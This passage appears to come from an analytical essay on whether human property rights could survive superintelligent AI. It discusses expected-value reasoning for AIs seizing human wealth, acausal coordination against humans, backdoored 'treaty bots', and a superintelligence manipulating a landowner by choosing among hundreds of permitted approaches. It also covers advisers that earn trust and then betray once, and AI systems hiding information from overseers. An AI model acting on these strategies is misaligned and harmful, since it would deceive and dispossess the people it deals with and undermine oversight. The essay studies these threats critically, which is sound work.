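If humans own 1 per cent as much as AIs do, *p* need only exceed 1 per cent, but if humans own as much as AIs do, no *p* is large enough, because a probability cannot exceed one. If the AIs might also lose the property they stole, the threshold becomes *H*/(*W* + *H*). This barely changes it when humans own 1 per cent as much, but lowers it to one half when the two own equal amounts.

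By this reasoning, humans are safest when they own little compared with AIs. Soon after AIs first receive property rights, humans will still own nearly everything, and an AI's fear of losing its own small savings will hardly restrain it from taking human property. Humans would then have to rely on being useful or on being able to fight back. The most dangerous period would be when AIs are strong but not yet rich, and paying them wages would shorten it.

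Different AIs would also face different risks. Suppose humans own one trillion dollars and AIs own 100 trillion, of which the strongest AIs hold 60 trillion and the weaker ones 40 trillion. If the AIs seized the humans' trillion, they would divide it in proportion to what they already own.

| | Strongest AIs | Weaker AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Own holdings | 60 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Share of the loot | 0.6 trillion | 0.4 trillion |
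| Rise in the chance of losing their own holdings | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Expected loss | 0.06 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Expected result | Gain of 0.54 trillion | Loss of 1.6 trillion |

The weaker AIs have good reason to object, but their objections protect humans only if they can make the strongest AIs lose more than 0.54 trillion. If the strongest AIs earn 5 per cent a year on their holdings, or three trillion, a strike that halved this income would have to last a little over four months to cause that loss. The strongest AIs might be able to replace the strikers before then.

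Whether humans are safe depends on *p*, which nobody can measure in advance. The value of *p* depends on what other AIs conclude when they see humans being robbed, and the robbers can influence that. They might announce that anyone may take property from biological humans but not from AIs. If other AIs found this so credible that *p* fell to one in a thousand, humans would be safe only if they owned less than a thousandth of what AIs own. In the example, that limit is 100 billion dollars, or about 12 dollars for each of eight billion people.

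The protection also depends on which owners the robbers target. A rule that allows robbing useless owners threatens every AI that may become obsolete, as Assadi told Filan, but a rule that allows robbing only humans doesn't, because AIs would stay exempt even after becoming obsolete.

### Other lines AIs might draw

Assadi discusses three alternatives to the existing property system that AIs might settle on. They might limit property to a single superintelligent agent, to agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or to AIs in general.

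He concedes that his argument fails if a single agent rapidly outgrows everyone else, because nobody whose opinion matters would be left to learn from the theft. He thinks this could happen if AI software improved itself explosively. Researchers measure this possibility with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Improvement accelerates if *r* is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1. Assadi thought that *r* might be about as likely as not to exceed 1, but the evidence came from a period when computing power and training data were also growing. In an explosion, the AIs would have to work with a fixed stock of chips and produce all their own data, so he put the chance at only 5 to 10 per cent.

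In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate, and add that several AIs might also merge or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. They count any number of copies working towards the same end as one AI. By that definition, a million programs could run the economy as one AI, with no other owner able to threaten it.

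Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without deciding that most of the Earth belongs to humans. They observe that people give animals legal protection only where it suits human values and tastes, and that nobody respected the dodo's property. They call AIs accepting human ownership of most of the Earth a "joint hallucination", in which AIs pretend that much slower and less intelligent creatures control nearly everything.

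Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an imagined city owned and run by mice, which vote by running over a board with options written on it. They predict that humans will end up with nearly all the real power, because the arrangement is so far from any equilibrium. This is a good argument against relying on a law simply because it is on the books. But it leaves out Assadi's reason for restraint, since nothing in the story suggests that the human residents' own property would be less secure if the mice lost theirs.

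Suppose one registry records both the mice's property and the humans' houses. Evicting the mice would still alarm hardly any homeowners, because people don't see the treatment of mice as a precedent for how they will be treated themselves. Sharing a registry with AIs therefore protects humans' property only if the AIs also see humans as owners of the same kind as themselves.

Assadi rejected the comparison with animals because animals cannot understand an offer, the reason Katja Grace gave about ants. Filan answered that a pig can understand not wanting to be killed, yet people eat pigs rather than spare them in the hope that AIs will one day spare people. Assadi replied that pigs do not follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never considered that something stronger might succeed them, whereas AIs will know it from the start. Filan objected that the pigs' behaviour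 was irrelevant, because an AI was supposed to spare humans out of fear of later AIs, not in return for anything humans did.

He was right about that, so Assadi's case depends on the claim that AIs will think ahead. Some evidence against it comes from people who already think ahead, such as those who work on AI risk. Filan guessed that they are more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but that most of them still aren't. Assadi is no longer vegetarian himself, and said that perhaps he should be again.

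He also doubts that AIs and humans would naturally form opposing camps. Most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and firms that employ both humans and AIs would have interests that cut across the divide. He thinks the divide would become much more prominent if people kept AIs as slaves, since slave revolts have sometimes ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people. Granting AIs rights would make it less prominent, and humans could blur it further by owning shares in the same companies as AIs. But the line between biological and artificial owners would remain easy to draw, except around uploads, and a line becomes a focal point largely because it is easy to draw.

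### Whether AIs could agree among themselves

The more easily AIs can coordinate, the less they need human property law. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to inspect one another's minds. AIs might also redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or two AIs might jointly oversee the building of a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not safely join such a project because they could not check the design.

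Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people, but not perfectly. Private information and commitment problems can stop even fully rational agents from agreeing. Exchanging source code would not solve this, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. A jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot, might contain a back door that one party hid and the other lacked the skill to find. He argues that robbing humans will damage an AI's reputation as long as AIs have to predict each other's conduct partly from past conduct.

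To rob humans safely, AIs would only have to agree on who counts as an owner, not solve every coordination problem. Even imperfect inspection might be enough, if it let an AI that robbed humans convince other AIs that it would never rob them. A focal point can also form without a treaty, if each AI expects the others to treat humans as acceptable targets.

Filan and Assadi also discussed acausal coordination, in which agents that cannot communicate act together because each can predict how the other reasons. In Filan's example, two agents in different galaxies each do something the other values, because each has worked out that the other will do its part if and only if it does its own. AIs with this skill might act together against humans without sending a message that anyone could intercept.

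Assadi accepts that someone who can simulate another agent in detail would use the simulation when deciding how to deal with it. He thinks humans could take part in such dealings, since somebody could emulate their brains or train a model on human data. But he rejects bargaining with completely unknown beings, because one can always invent more of them with contrary demands. Filan replies that some kinds of beings are more likely than others, and that one can say something about any civilisation that arose by evolution.

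An AI might also leave humans' property alone because it concludes that if it robs those weaker than itself, stronger AIs that reason in the same way will rob it. That would give it a reason for restraint even if no other AI ever learned of the theft. But the AI would first have to see its own position as similar to that of humans, and an AI that treats the two as different would not accept this reasoning.

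### Growing up under the same law

Assadi's broadest reply is that AIs will join human institutions gradually rather than arrive as a finished society with its own. When he wrote, AI models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He inferred that they would spend a long time working alongside people and relying on human courts and contracts. By the time human labour was worthless, AIs would have savings in a system inherited from humans, and switching to another would be difficult.

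Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon does not take his cart. Assadi concludes that owners can differ greatly in sophistication and still respect each other's property, provided they started out in the same legal system. The clearest case he knows of a total seizure that benefited those who carried it out is the colonisation of Tasmania, where the gap in sophistication was enormous and the two sides shared no law. Filan granted that very few improvements in coordination are as large as the invention of language, but thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already made all of them.

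Amazon also leaves the ice cream seller alone because a court would punish it for robbing him. The comparison would be much stronger evidence if Amazon employed the judges and the police and still left him alone.

In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Jan Kulveit argues that most economic models assume property rights and their enforcement. Owning something often means having a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has consequences only because the state has a monopoly on violence, can monitor what people do, and is willing to act as an independent enforcer. A model that assumes stable property therefore also assumes something about who holds power.

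A landowner's title is an entry in a registry. If AIs come to run the registry, hear the disputes and command the police, the title will protect her only as far as those AIs are willing to enforce it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour reduces a society's incentives to care about humans, while making whoever already has power more effective and harder to dislodge. That is a reason to expect less protection from any government, whether or not AIs run it.

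Kulveit also warns against analyses that rest on many assumptions. If an analysis needs ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of being right overall. Some of Assadi's assumptions are probably true or false together, so his argument is more likely to hold than multiplying their probabilities would suggest. But it still needs quite a few. He and Filan agreed that it works best if there are many AIs at different levels of ability, no single AI gets far ahead of the others, progress continues, and AIs are not specifically hostile to humans.

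Filan also worried that a single bad decision by one AI might weaken the others' reasons not to rob humans. Even if robbing humans never benefited an AI, each might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing it anyway. If the AIs decide independently, the chance of at least one theft is 39 per cent with a hundred AIs and 92 per cent with five hundred. Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system. He put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

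### Losing property without a theft

An open seizure frightens other owners because they recognise it as theft. AIs could take property without alarming other owners by changing rules that apply to everyone. For example, a legislature might tax land each year at 80 per cent of what its most productive user could earn from it. The upland is worth 100,000 dollars a year to the superintelligence, so the tax would be 80,000, but the landowner makes only 20,000 from her sheep. Even if she leased the land for the 60,000 that the superintelligence first offered, she would owe 20,000 more than she received. She would have to sell, and at a low price, because the buyer would owe the same tax. An AI that owned similar land could pay the tax and still keep 20,000 a year.

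Shareholders can lose out in a similar way. Suppose a woman owns 400 of a company's 1,000 shares, and the company is worth a million dollars. The directors, who do not need her consent, give another 1,000 shares to the company's AI employees as a bonus. She still owns her 400 shares, but they are now a fifth of the company instead of two-fifths, and their value has fallen from 400,000 dollars to 200,000. She may recover some of this loss if the bonus makes the employees work harder.

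A reader of Hanson's reply thought that hyperinflation could wipe out all inherited wealth and leave humans with only what they could earn. The same reader imagined that 100 trillion AIs might vote to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, feeds fires and spoils lubricants. Ten billion humans could not outvote them. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive who needed it, but anyone born later would have to buy it at the market price. The vote would leave everyone's deeds and bank balances unchanged, but it would make having children a luxury.

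Changes like these need not make AIs fear for their own property, so *p* barely rises. General rules still give humans some protection, because AIs that own land would also pay the land tax and might vote against it. Humans are therefore safest when they hold the same assets as AIs on the same terms, and most exposed when they depend on things only humans need, such as farmland and breathable air. Even assets that both groups hold are vulnerable if tax proceeds are divided equally among voters. With 100 trillion AIs and ten billion humans, the humans would together receive about one ten-thousandth of the money.

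Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation. He accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, and he thinks Thomas Jefferson's plan to press the Cherokee into giving up most of their land was an example. He also expects AIs to own most property eventually, even if nobody breaks the law, because they will earn more than humans and invest what they earn.

### Peaceful disempowerment

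Matthew Barnett, who favours giving AIs legal freedoms, thinks people should be much less worried about that last prospect. He distinguishes peaceful from violent disempowerment. In the peaceful case, humans lose most of their relative wealth, status and influence, but keep their rights and are not attacked. He would not call it peaceful if AIs stole all human wealth or heated the atmosphere until everyone died. Barnett also argues that a sophisticated mind's claim to freedom should not depend on whether it is biological, so he does not think human dominance must be preserved whatever the consequences.

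He compares humans with the landed aristocrats who dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats lost that position within a century or two, but many invested in industry and became richer. Humans could also become richer while their share of the world's wealth shrank. If that share fell from 90 per cent to 1 per cent while total wealth grew a thousandfold, they would be about eleven times as rich as before.

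But they would remain rich only while the rules favoured them, and owners of 1 per cent of the wealth might have little say over the rules. The aristocrats had an advantage that humans may lack, because industrialists owned land and houses too, and a law that stripped dukes of their estates could easily have been used against factory owners. Lawful erosion of wealth also fits none of Barnett's categories. A land tax passed by an honest majority is neither violence nor theft, but it could leave people as poor as a robbery would.

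*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that gives both humans and AIs rights and obligations. AIs would have a right to continuity, which would make deleting one a crime, and they would own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing power they need to exist. They would also pay taxes and be liable for the harm they cause. Sekatskaya thinks a superintelligence would try to take over mainly because humans can switch it off. If the law already secured its survival, it would have little reason to fight a damaging war for it.

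She expects there to be many superintelligent systems, which would want the contract to protect them from each other as well as from humans. If one attempted a takeover, the others could respond just as quickly. This is a good reason to expect resistance to a lone aggressor, but not to a change that all the AIs favour. Humans would also lose one of their few ways of enforcing the contract themselves if they gave up the power to switch AIs off.

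Sekatskaya's case for lasting peace depends largely on humans being useful to AIs. Humans would supply the power grids, microchips and legal institutions that AIs need, and an attack would put these at risk. She concedes that no contract can guarantee peace, and that an advanced system might eventually automate the physical work. People who produce nothing would then have to rely on AIs' fear of one another, as in Assadi's argument, or on AIs having made respect for humans part of their character. Sekatskaya regards the second as the best outcome.

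One part of her proposal could be extended to deal with lawful erosion. She wants an AI's ownership of its weights and computing power to be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. The contract could give humans the same sort of claim to air, water and enough land to feed themselves, so that no tax, vote or sale could take these away. Humans would then have a guaranteed minimum that did not depend on their share of the world's wealth, as long as the AIs enforcing the contract had more to lose than to gain by amending it.

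## How foresight and manipulation could empty rights without breaking them

An owner who is free to sell her property can lose it by agreeing to give it up, without a theft, a tax or a vote. A buyer that can predict what will make her agree doesn't need to break any rule. The superintelligence used this method when it persuaded the upland's owner to accept a flat by the sea, and the form that rights take made its task easier.

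### Rules about acts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person, whatever the goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the right to life as he understands it does not set a goal of minimizing killings, but forbids killing one innocent person even when that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three.

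Nozick's basic rights are also negative, so people may do anything that no right forbids. A holder can waive these rights, as a boxer waives his right not to be punched by agreeing to a match.

An agent that sees far ahead can exploit these features together. The landowner's right forbids the superintelligence to enter her upland without her consent. The superintelligence may still write to her, sponsor the village fair or open a café by the sea, and her right does not forbid it to end up owning the river. If it can foresee the result of each permitted act, it can search for one that leads to her signature and perform only that one.

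### Five hundred approaches

Suppose the superintelligence could approach her in 500 permitted ways that differ in wording, timing and messenger, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of winning her consent. The probability that all 500 would fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, so the probability that at least one would work is about 99.3 per cent.

A salesman who doesn't know which pitch will persuade a customer has to try them one at a time, and she would send him away long before the hundredth. An agent with perfect foresight knows which pitch will work and sends only that one, in a letter. Anyone who later examined the agent's conduct would find a single polite offer, which the customer accepted.

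A law that allowed buyers one offer a year would therefore stop the salesman but not the superintelligence. To protect her, the law would have to reduce the number of approaches the agent can choose from. Its chance of finding one that works falls to 39.5 per cent with 50 approaches and to 4.9 per cent with five. A legislature might require every offer for land to arrive on a fixed day, on a standard form stating only the price and terms. It would also have to address all the lawful ways the buyer could influence her before that day.

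Neither assumption in the calculation is realistic. Whether one letter would persuade an owner is good evidence of whether the next would. Suppose nine owners in ten would never sell, and the tenth has a 10 per cent chance of accepting any given letter. A letter to a random owner still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but a superintelligence choosing from 500 letters now succeeds with only about 10 per cent of owners. Clever wording won't persuade an owner who has firmly decided to keep her land, unless the superintelligence finds a permitted way to weaken that decision.

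No agent has perfect foresight either. Suppose it recognises four in five approaches that would work, but also wrongly selects one in twenty that would not. An approach it selects then has about a 14 per cent chance of working. That is much better than 1 per cent, but she will still probably refuse. If it wrongly selects only one in a thousand, the chance rises to 89 per cent. Nobody knows what these rates would be for a superintelligence, and persuasion trials with present AI systems cannot establish them.

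### Better off by which preferences

Suppose the landowner would have refused anything below 900,000 dollars a year ago. The buyer then spent the year carefully choosing what news she saw and whom she spent time with, and now she would accept 300,000. If the buyer pays her 400,000, she gains 100,000 dollars by her present preferences but loses 500,000 by last year's, and the Pareto test counts only her present preferences.

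The test can even approve a series of trades that plainly harms her. An AI dealer that has no use for the river and wants only money could buy the upland for 400,000 dollars, revive her old attachment to it, and sell it back to her for 890,000. Each trade would leave both sides better off by their preferences at the time, but she would end up with the same land and 490,000 dollars less.

This is a serious problem for *Gaming the Future*, because consent doesn't necessarily lead to better situations if one player can change the preferences by which the others judge them.

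A rule could require a trade to benefit the seller by both her earlier and her later preferences. That would block the dealer, but it would also stop a woman with failing knees and grandchildren on the coast from selling a farm she once loved. A better standard would be the preferences the seller would have had if the buyer had left her alone. Nobody can observe those preferences, and the buyer may be the one best able to estimate them.

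### Whether her consent counts

Nozick's own test of voluntariness makes it hard for a defender of her rights to argue that consent obtained in this way does not waive anything. *Libertarianism, Freedom and the Problem of Circularity* (Dominiak, 2018) reports that, under this test, when other people's actions limit what someone can do, her choice is non-voluntary only if they had no right to act as they did. The superintelligence had a right to take every step, so by this test she sold voluntarily.

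The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this reasoning is circular, since it explains injustice by the absence of freedom and the absence of freedom by the violation of rights. He imagined two farmers. Fred fences off a path that Victor has a legal right to use. Giles fences off a similar path that William has used only because Giles tolerated it. On Nozick's test, Fred forces Victor to go another way, but Giles does not force William. Cohen thought both farmers used force equally.

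Dominiak defends Nozick by arguing that Cohen's view leads to a contradiction. Giles is free to build the fence, but if building it forced William to do something, it would violate William's rights, and Giles would have a duty not to build it. Cohen can avoid this contradiction by denying that forcing someone always violates a right, which is close to what his example was meant to show.

The rights-based test does match some ordinary judgements. In an example from the legal scholar Richard Epstein, a cleaner agrees to wash a man's clothes for ten dollars and then keeps them until he pays fifteen. The customer can recover the extra five, because the cleaner made him choose between his clothes and his money when he was entitled to both. A cleaner who asks for fifteen at the outset does him no wrong. By the same test, though, a superintelligence would not wrong the upland's owner if it bought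 every farm around her land and closed the lanes she had used with her neighbours' permission.

Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, criticised Nozick's definition and laid the groundwork for another, on which a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. This definition covers the owner who can no longer reach her own fields, but not the one who moved to the coast, because she could have gone on grazing sheep comfortably. Nozick and Olsaretti both look for the fault in a person's options, whereas the philosopher Joseph Raz observed that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches a decision without changing her options.

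### What counts as manipulation

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. If they are right, the landowner never waived her claim, and the superintelligence has secretly broken her right. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts fall into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

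The bypassing accounts would fit subliminal advertising if it worked as people imagine, but few real cases are so extreme. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. That leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which their targets notice. Trickery accounts cover any attempt to give someone a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or attention to the wrong thing, but peer pressure need not involve any of these. Pressure accounts place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, but they miss tricks that put no pressure on anyone.

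Other philosophers look at the influencer's attitude. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as causal levers, so a bad reason serves as well as a good one. Michael Klenk describes manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the influencer wants.

Suppose the superintelligence sends the landowner a truthful letter explaining who wants the upland, why, and at what price, along with a photograph of a flat with a sea view. It chose this approach from 500 permitted ones because it foresaw that the photograph would remind her of a holiday with her late husband.

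| Account of manipulation | Does the letter qualify? |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Partly, since she sees the photograph but not why the buyer chose it |
| Trickery | Perhaps, if the photograph draws her attention away from things that matter more |
| Pressure | No, since refusing costs her nothing |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes, if the buyer would have used a bad reason just as readily |

The last account fits the case best, but it depends on what the buyer cared about when it chose the letter. An honest neighbour with a flat to sell might have sent her the same letter. Klenk's approach can at least be applied to software that may have no intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many versions of a screen and keeps whichever makes people buy more. It would find manipulative designs whether or not anybody wanted it to.

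Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is wrong in itself. Sarah Buss points out that it usually leaves the target to make her own choice, and that courtship would be difficult without some of it. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On her view, anyone who condemns the letter has to say which of the landowner's rights it infringed, and it infringed none of the ordinary rights to life, property and contract.

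### A right against manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right against manipulation. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition would be enough for the forms that governments should regulate. Such a right would answer Gibert's question, but its value to the landowner would depend on how often someone detected a breach.

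Suppose a manipulated sale is worth $600,000 to the superintelligence, and a court that discovers the manipulation cancels the sale and imposes a $3 million fine. Manipulation is then profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in six. If courts discovered only one case in a thousand, the fine would have to be about $600 million to deter the superintelligence, and an honest buyer would face the same fine if a court wrongly found manipulation.

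Even these figures are too favourable to the landowner, because they are calculated as if discovery were a matter of luck. An agent with foresight would manipulate people in exactly the cases where it predicted that nobody would find out. A regulator who caught one in six manipulative human salesmen could not expect to catch such an agent as often.

The owner could protect herself more simply by giving up the power to consent. If she put the upland into a trust that could not sell it for thirty years, the superintelligence could not get her title during that time, whatever it wrote to her. But she also couldn't sell if her knees gave out. Nozick held that owning a thing means having the right to decide what happens to it, and he wanted rights to protect people's choices even against well-meant interference. Setting up the trust herself would be one of those choices, while a law that forced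 it on her would be interference.

### What the contract leaves out

Foresight also helps the stronger party after a fair agreement. Economists and lawyers have long found that contracts almost never cover everything, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this finding to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Even a promise that looks complete, such as one to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday, leaves out hurricanes and rotten peas. People cannot imagine every contingency, and writing down those they can is expensive. Some facts cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them. A party that notices a gap may also keep quiet because mentioning it would give away something valuable.

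Suppose the landowner thinks soberly about the rent and leases the river to the superintelligence after all. The superintelligence foresees that in a dry August the warm water it returns to the river will kill the grass on her lower meadow. She does not foresee this, and the lease does not mention temperature, so the superintelligence can ruin the meadow without breaking any term of the lease.

Among people, law and custom fill many such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her way, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't cover vases. She knows that a court might make her pay for the damage, that employers might hear about it, and that she would feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution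 to this problem will need AI that can consult such outside norms, because a fixed list of human values would be as impossible to write as a complete contract.

A superintelligence that treated unwritten terms as binding would warn the landowner about the meadow. But understanding the norms is not enough, because an agent that could predict how a court would fill each gap could also predict which gaps the court would overlook.

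### Formal and real authority

A person might still own everything and sign every document while someone else makes the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the directors usually know more and so get their way.

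In their model, a principal and an agent choose among several projects, some of them very harmful. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks her favourite. If only the agent is informed, it recommends its own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be riskier. The agent therefore gets its way with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the landowner understands one proposal in twenty and the superintelligence understands 99 in a hundred, the superintelligence makes about 94 per cent of the decisions and she makes 5 per cent. In the remaining 1 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

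This result depends on more than the principal's ignorance. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the two parties' interests partly coincide, so that the agent's recommendations are, on average, good for the principal. If their interests were opposed, she would do better to refuse everything. But a superintelligence could easily meet this condition. Suppose it makes ten proposals a year. Nine gain her 1,000 dollars each, and the tenth, the one it cares about, costs her 8,000. If she cannot tell them apart, she does better to approve all ten, which leaves her 1,000 dollars ahead, than to refuse them all.

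Overload and urgency also shift real authority towards the agent. For example, members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis is finished usually have to accept it. A superintelligence could create both conditions by sending the landowner forty proposals a week, each expiring within an hour.

The agent could remedy this by informing the owner, but it may not want to. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent may communicate less when it expects an informed principal to overrule it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a strategic AI, whose willingness to share information may depend on whether humans could use that information to intervene. An owner who approves whatever she is shown keeps her title but loses most of what Barzel and Allen call her economic right.

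### Limits on prediction

All this assumes that a superintelligence could predict people well, but there may be a limit to how well anyone can. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases its case for a limit on chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in some systems to grow exponentially. Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days for this reason. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast last only ten days longer. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, so no amount of intelligence would remove the limit.

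Individual neurons and small neural networks can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson say nobody yet knows whether the whole brain does. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

Several readers replied that steering something requires much less than predicting it. An expert pinball player cannot say where the ball will be in a minute but can keep it within reach of the flippers. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the weather. A superintelligence might likewise watch how the landowner responds each week and adjust what it does next. One reader pointed out that human manipulators already succeed without foreseeing anyone's behaviour in detail.

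Other readers noticed that this kind of steering needs constant contact. If chaos in the mind makes each influence fade, an owner who spent a month out of contact might come back with her own opinions. One reader added that people can make themselves harder to steer by basing decisions on randomness that nobody else can influence. For example, the landowner could roll a die to decide in which month she would read offers. That would protect her from a letter timed for a particular month, but not from one that would work in any month.

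The buyer needs to control the seller only until she signs, so a long cooling-off period would help. European consumers can cancel most online purchases within fourteen days. A law could give sellers of land six months and require the buyer, and anyone working for it, to leave them alone during that time. If the seller's consent depended on the buyer's steady attention, it would have time to fade. To enforce the rule, a court would still have to know who was working for the buyer.

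Chaos protects individuals from prediction better than it protects groups. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its next behaviour is not. A superintelligence that needed a river, but no particular one, could write to 10,000 upland owners. If each offer had a 1 per cent chance of success, it could expect to buy land from about 100 of them, without knowing in advance which ones.

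### What the law does about experts

The law protects patients who know far less than their surgeons, and clients who know far less than their lawyers, without requiring them to study medicine or law. It punishes fraud, cancels some transactions in which one person had too much influence over another, and imposes fiduciary duties on people who manage others' affairs, requiring them to act loyally and avoid conflicts of interest.

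Fraud requires a falsehood or something close to it, so the truthful letter would not qualify. Undue influence comes closer to covering it. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, given it her property and vowed obedience to its superior. The English judges found no dishonesty, but most of them thought she could have recovered what was left, because she had made the gifts under the superior's influence and without independent advice. She lost because she had waited about six years after leaving the sisterhood to sue. A landowner who was still happy by the sea after six years would also lose.

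Fiduciary law can bar a trustee from profiting from his position even if he acted honestly, which makes it well suited to very unequal parties. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee renewed it for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, without finding that he had acted dishonestly. A judge can apply such a rule without being as clever as the trustee, because she only has to decide whether he profited from his position.

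That partly answers the worry that courts could not judge a superintelligence, but the rule has limits. An ordinary buyer is not a fiduciary and may look after its own interests, so a legislature would first have to impose the duty on any agent that knew vastly more than the people it dealt with. Fiduciaries may also profit if the client gives informed consent, which this agent is good at obtaining. To judge skill, courts rely on other experts, as when surgeons testify about another surgeon's work, and perhaps only another superintelligence could testify about the lower meadow.

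Judges could ignore how she came to consent and look only at the price, cancelling any sale in which a superintelligence paid less than independent valuers thought the land was worth. If the valuers named a figure above 400,000 dollars, this would stop the dealer's purchase, but it would also change what she owns. Lawyers say that a property rule protects a claim when nobody may take the thing without the owner's consent, and that a liability rule protects it when others may take the thing if they compensate her. A buyer that can always get her consent, and only has to pay a fair price, in effect faces a liability rule, so she would be paid fairly but could not stop it from taking the land.

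Legislators have been slow to act against manipulation as such. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* argues that this is because manipulation comes in too many shades for a society that values free markets and free expression to regulate easily. It also argues that the case for a legal response grows stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish and its efforts to bypass deliberation more successful. Both conditions would hold in the landowner's case.

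### Hiring an adviser

An AI adviser as capable as the buyer could tell her why the photograph was in the envelope and what warm water does to grass. It would help with the letter, the lease and the forty proposals a week. But she would have to rely on a second agent whose reasoning she could not follow.

Advice that is usually right also discourages people from checking it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models a principal who can let either an AI or a human employee decide. The AI's choices may match the principal's wishes more closely, but the employee has less reason to study the options if the AI will decide. When the principal wants that effort, she is more likely to leave the decision to the employee and to spend less on making the AI reliable. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the work (2020)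 compares the danger to falling asleep at the wheel. The landowner is a principal, not an employee, but she too has less reason to read a lease when her adviser has been right about the last fifty. Real authority then passes from the buyer to the adviser, and the landowner never regains it.

She could hire several advisers. If three advisers each miss one trap in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will miss the same trap only once in a thousand. But if one company trained them all on the same data, or the buyer has found a way to influence that company, all three may miss the same one trap in ten. If the advisers and the buyer are AIs that can inspect one another's minds, the advisers might also find it easier to reach an agreement with the buyer than with her.

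How she pays her advisers also matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs, which leads them to tell customers that cars in good condition need work. An adviser that earned a commission on each completed sale would have a similar reason to favor the buyer's terms. A fixed fee removes that incentive but gives the adviser no particular reason to work hard.

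She can judge some advice by its results. If an adviser predicts each month what her wool will fetch and which ewes will fall ill, she can check its predictions without understanding its methods. But an adviser that meant to betray her could build a perfect record on wool, then use her trust to mislead her once, about the sale of the river. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss another possible sign of good faith, a system's willingness to ask humans for guidance. They argue that a system whose aims differ from humans' loses more by asking, but that a strategic system could make the sign unreliable by asking only when the answer would make little difference to it.

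She doesn't need to trust an adviser as much if it can veto a sale but not make one. If it dishonestly favours the buyer, it will let a bad offer through, but she will be no worse off than without it, as long as she still reads the offers herself. If it vetoes too much, she will miss some good prices and keep grazing sheep.

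## How uploads differ from other superintelligent agents

The landowner would know much more about the buyer's motives if it had begun as someone she knew. Suppose the agent that wants her river is an upload of her nephew Owen, who learned to swim in it. The upload is a software copy of his brain, which Hanson calls an "em". On its first day it has Owen's memories, affections and grudges.

The upload also has only Owen's abilities. It could become far more capable than any human by running faster, working as a large team of copies, or editing its own mind, but each of these weakens some of the reasons for trusting it.

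### What an upload inherits

Owen probably has the niceness that Carlsmith attributes to many humans, and nobody had to work out how to give it to him. He has lived under property law all his life. He knows what his aunt would count as a trick and what a decent tenant does without being told, so he would probably warn her about the lower meadow.

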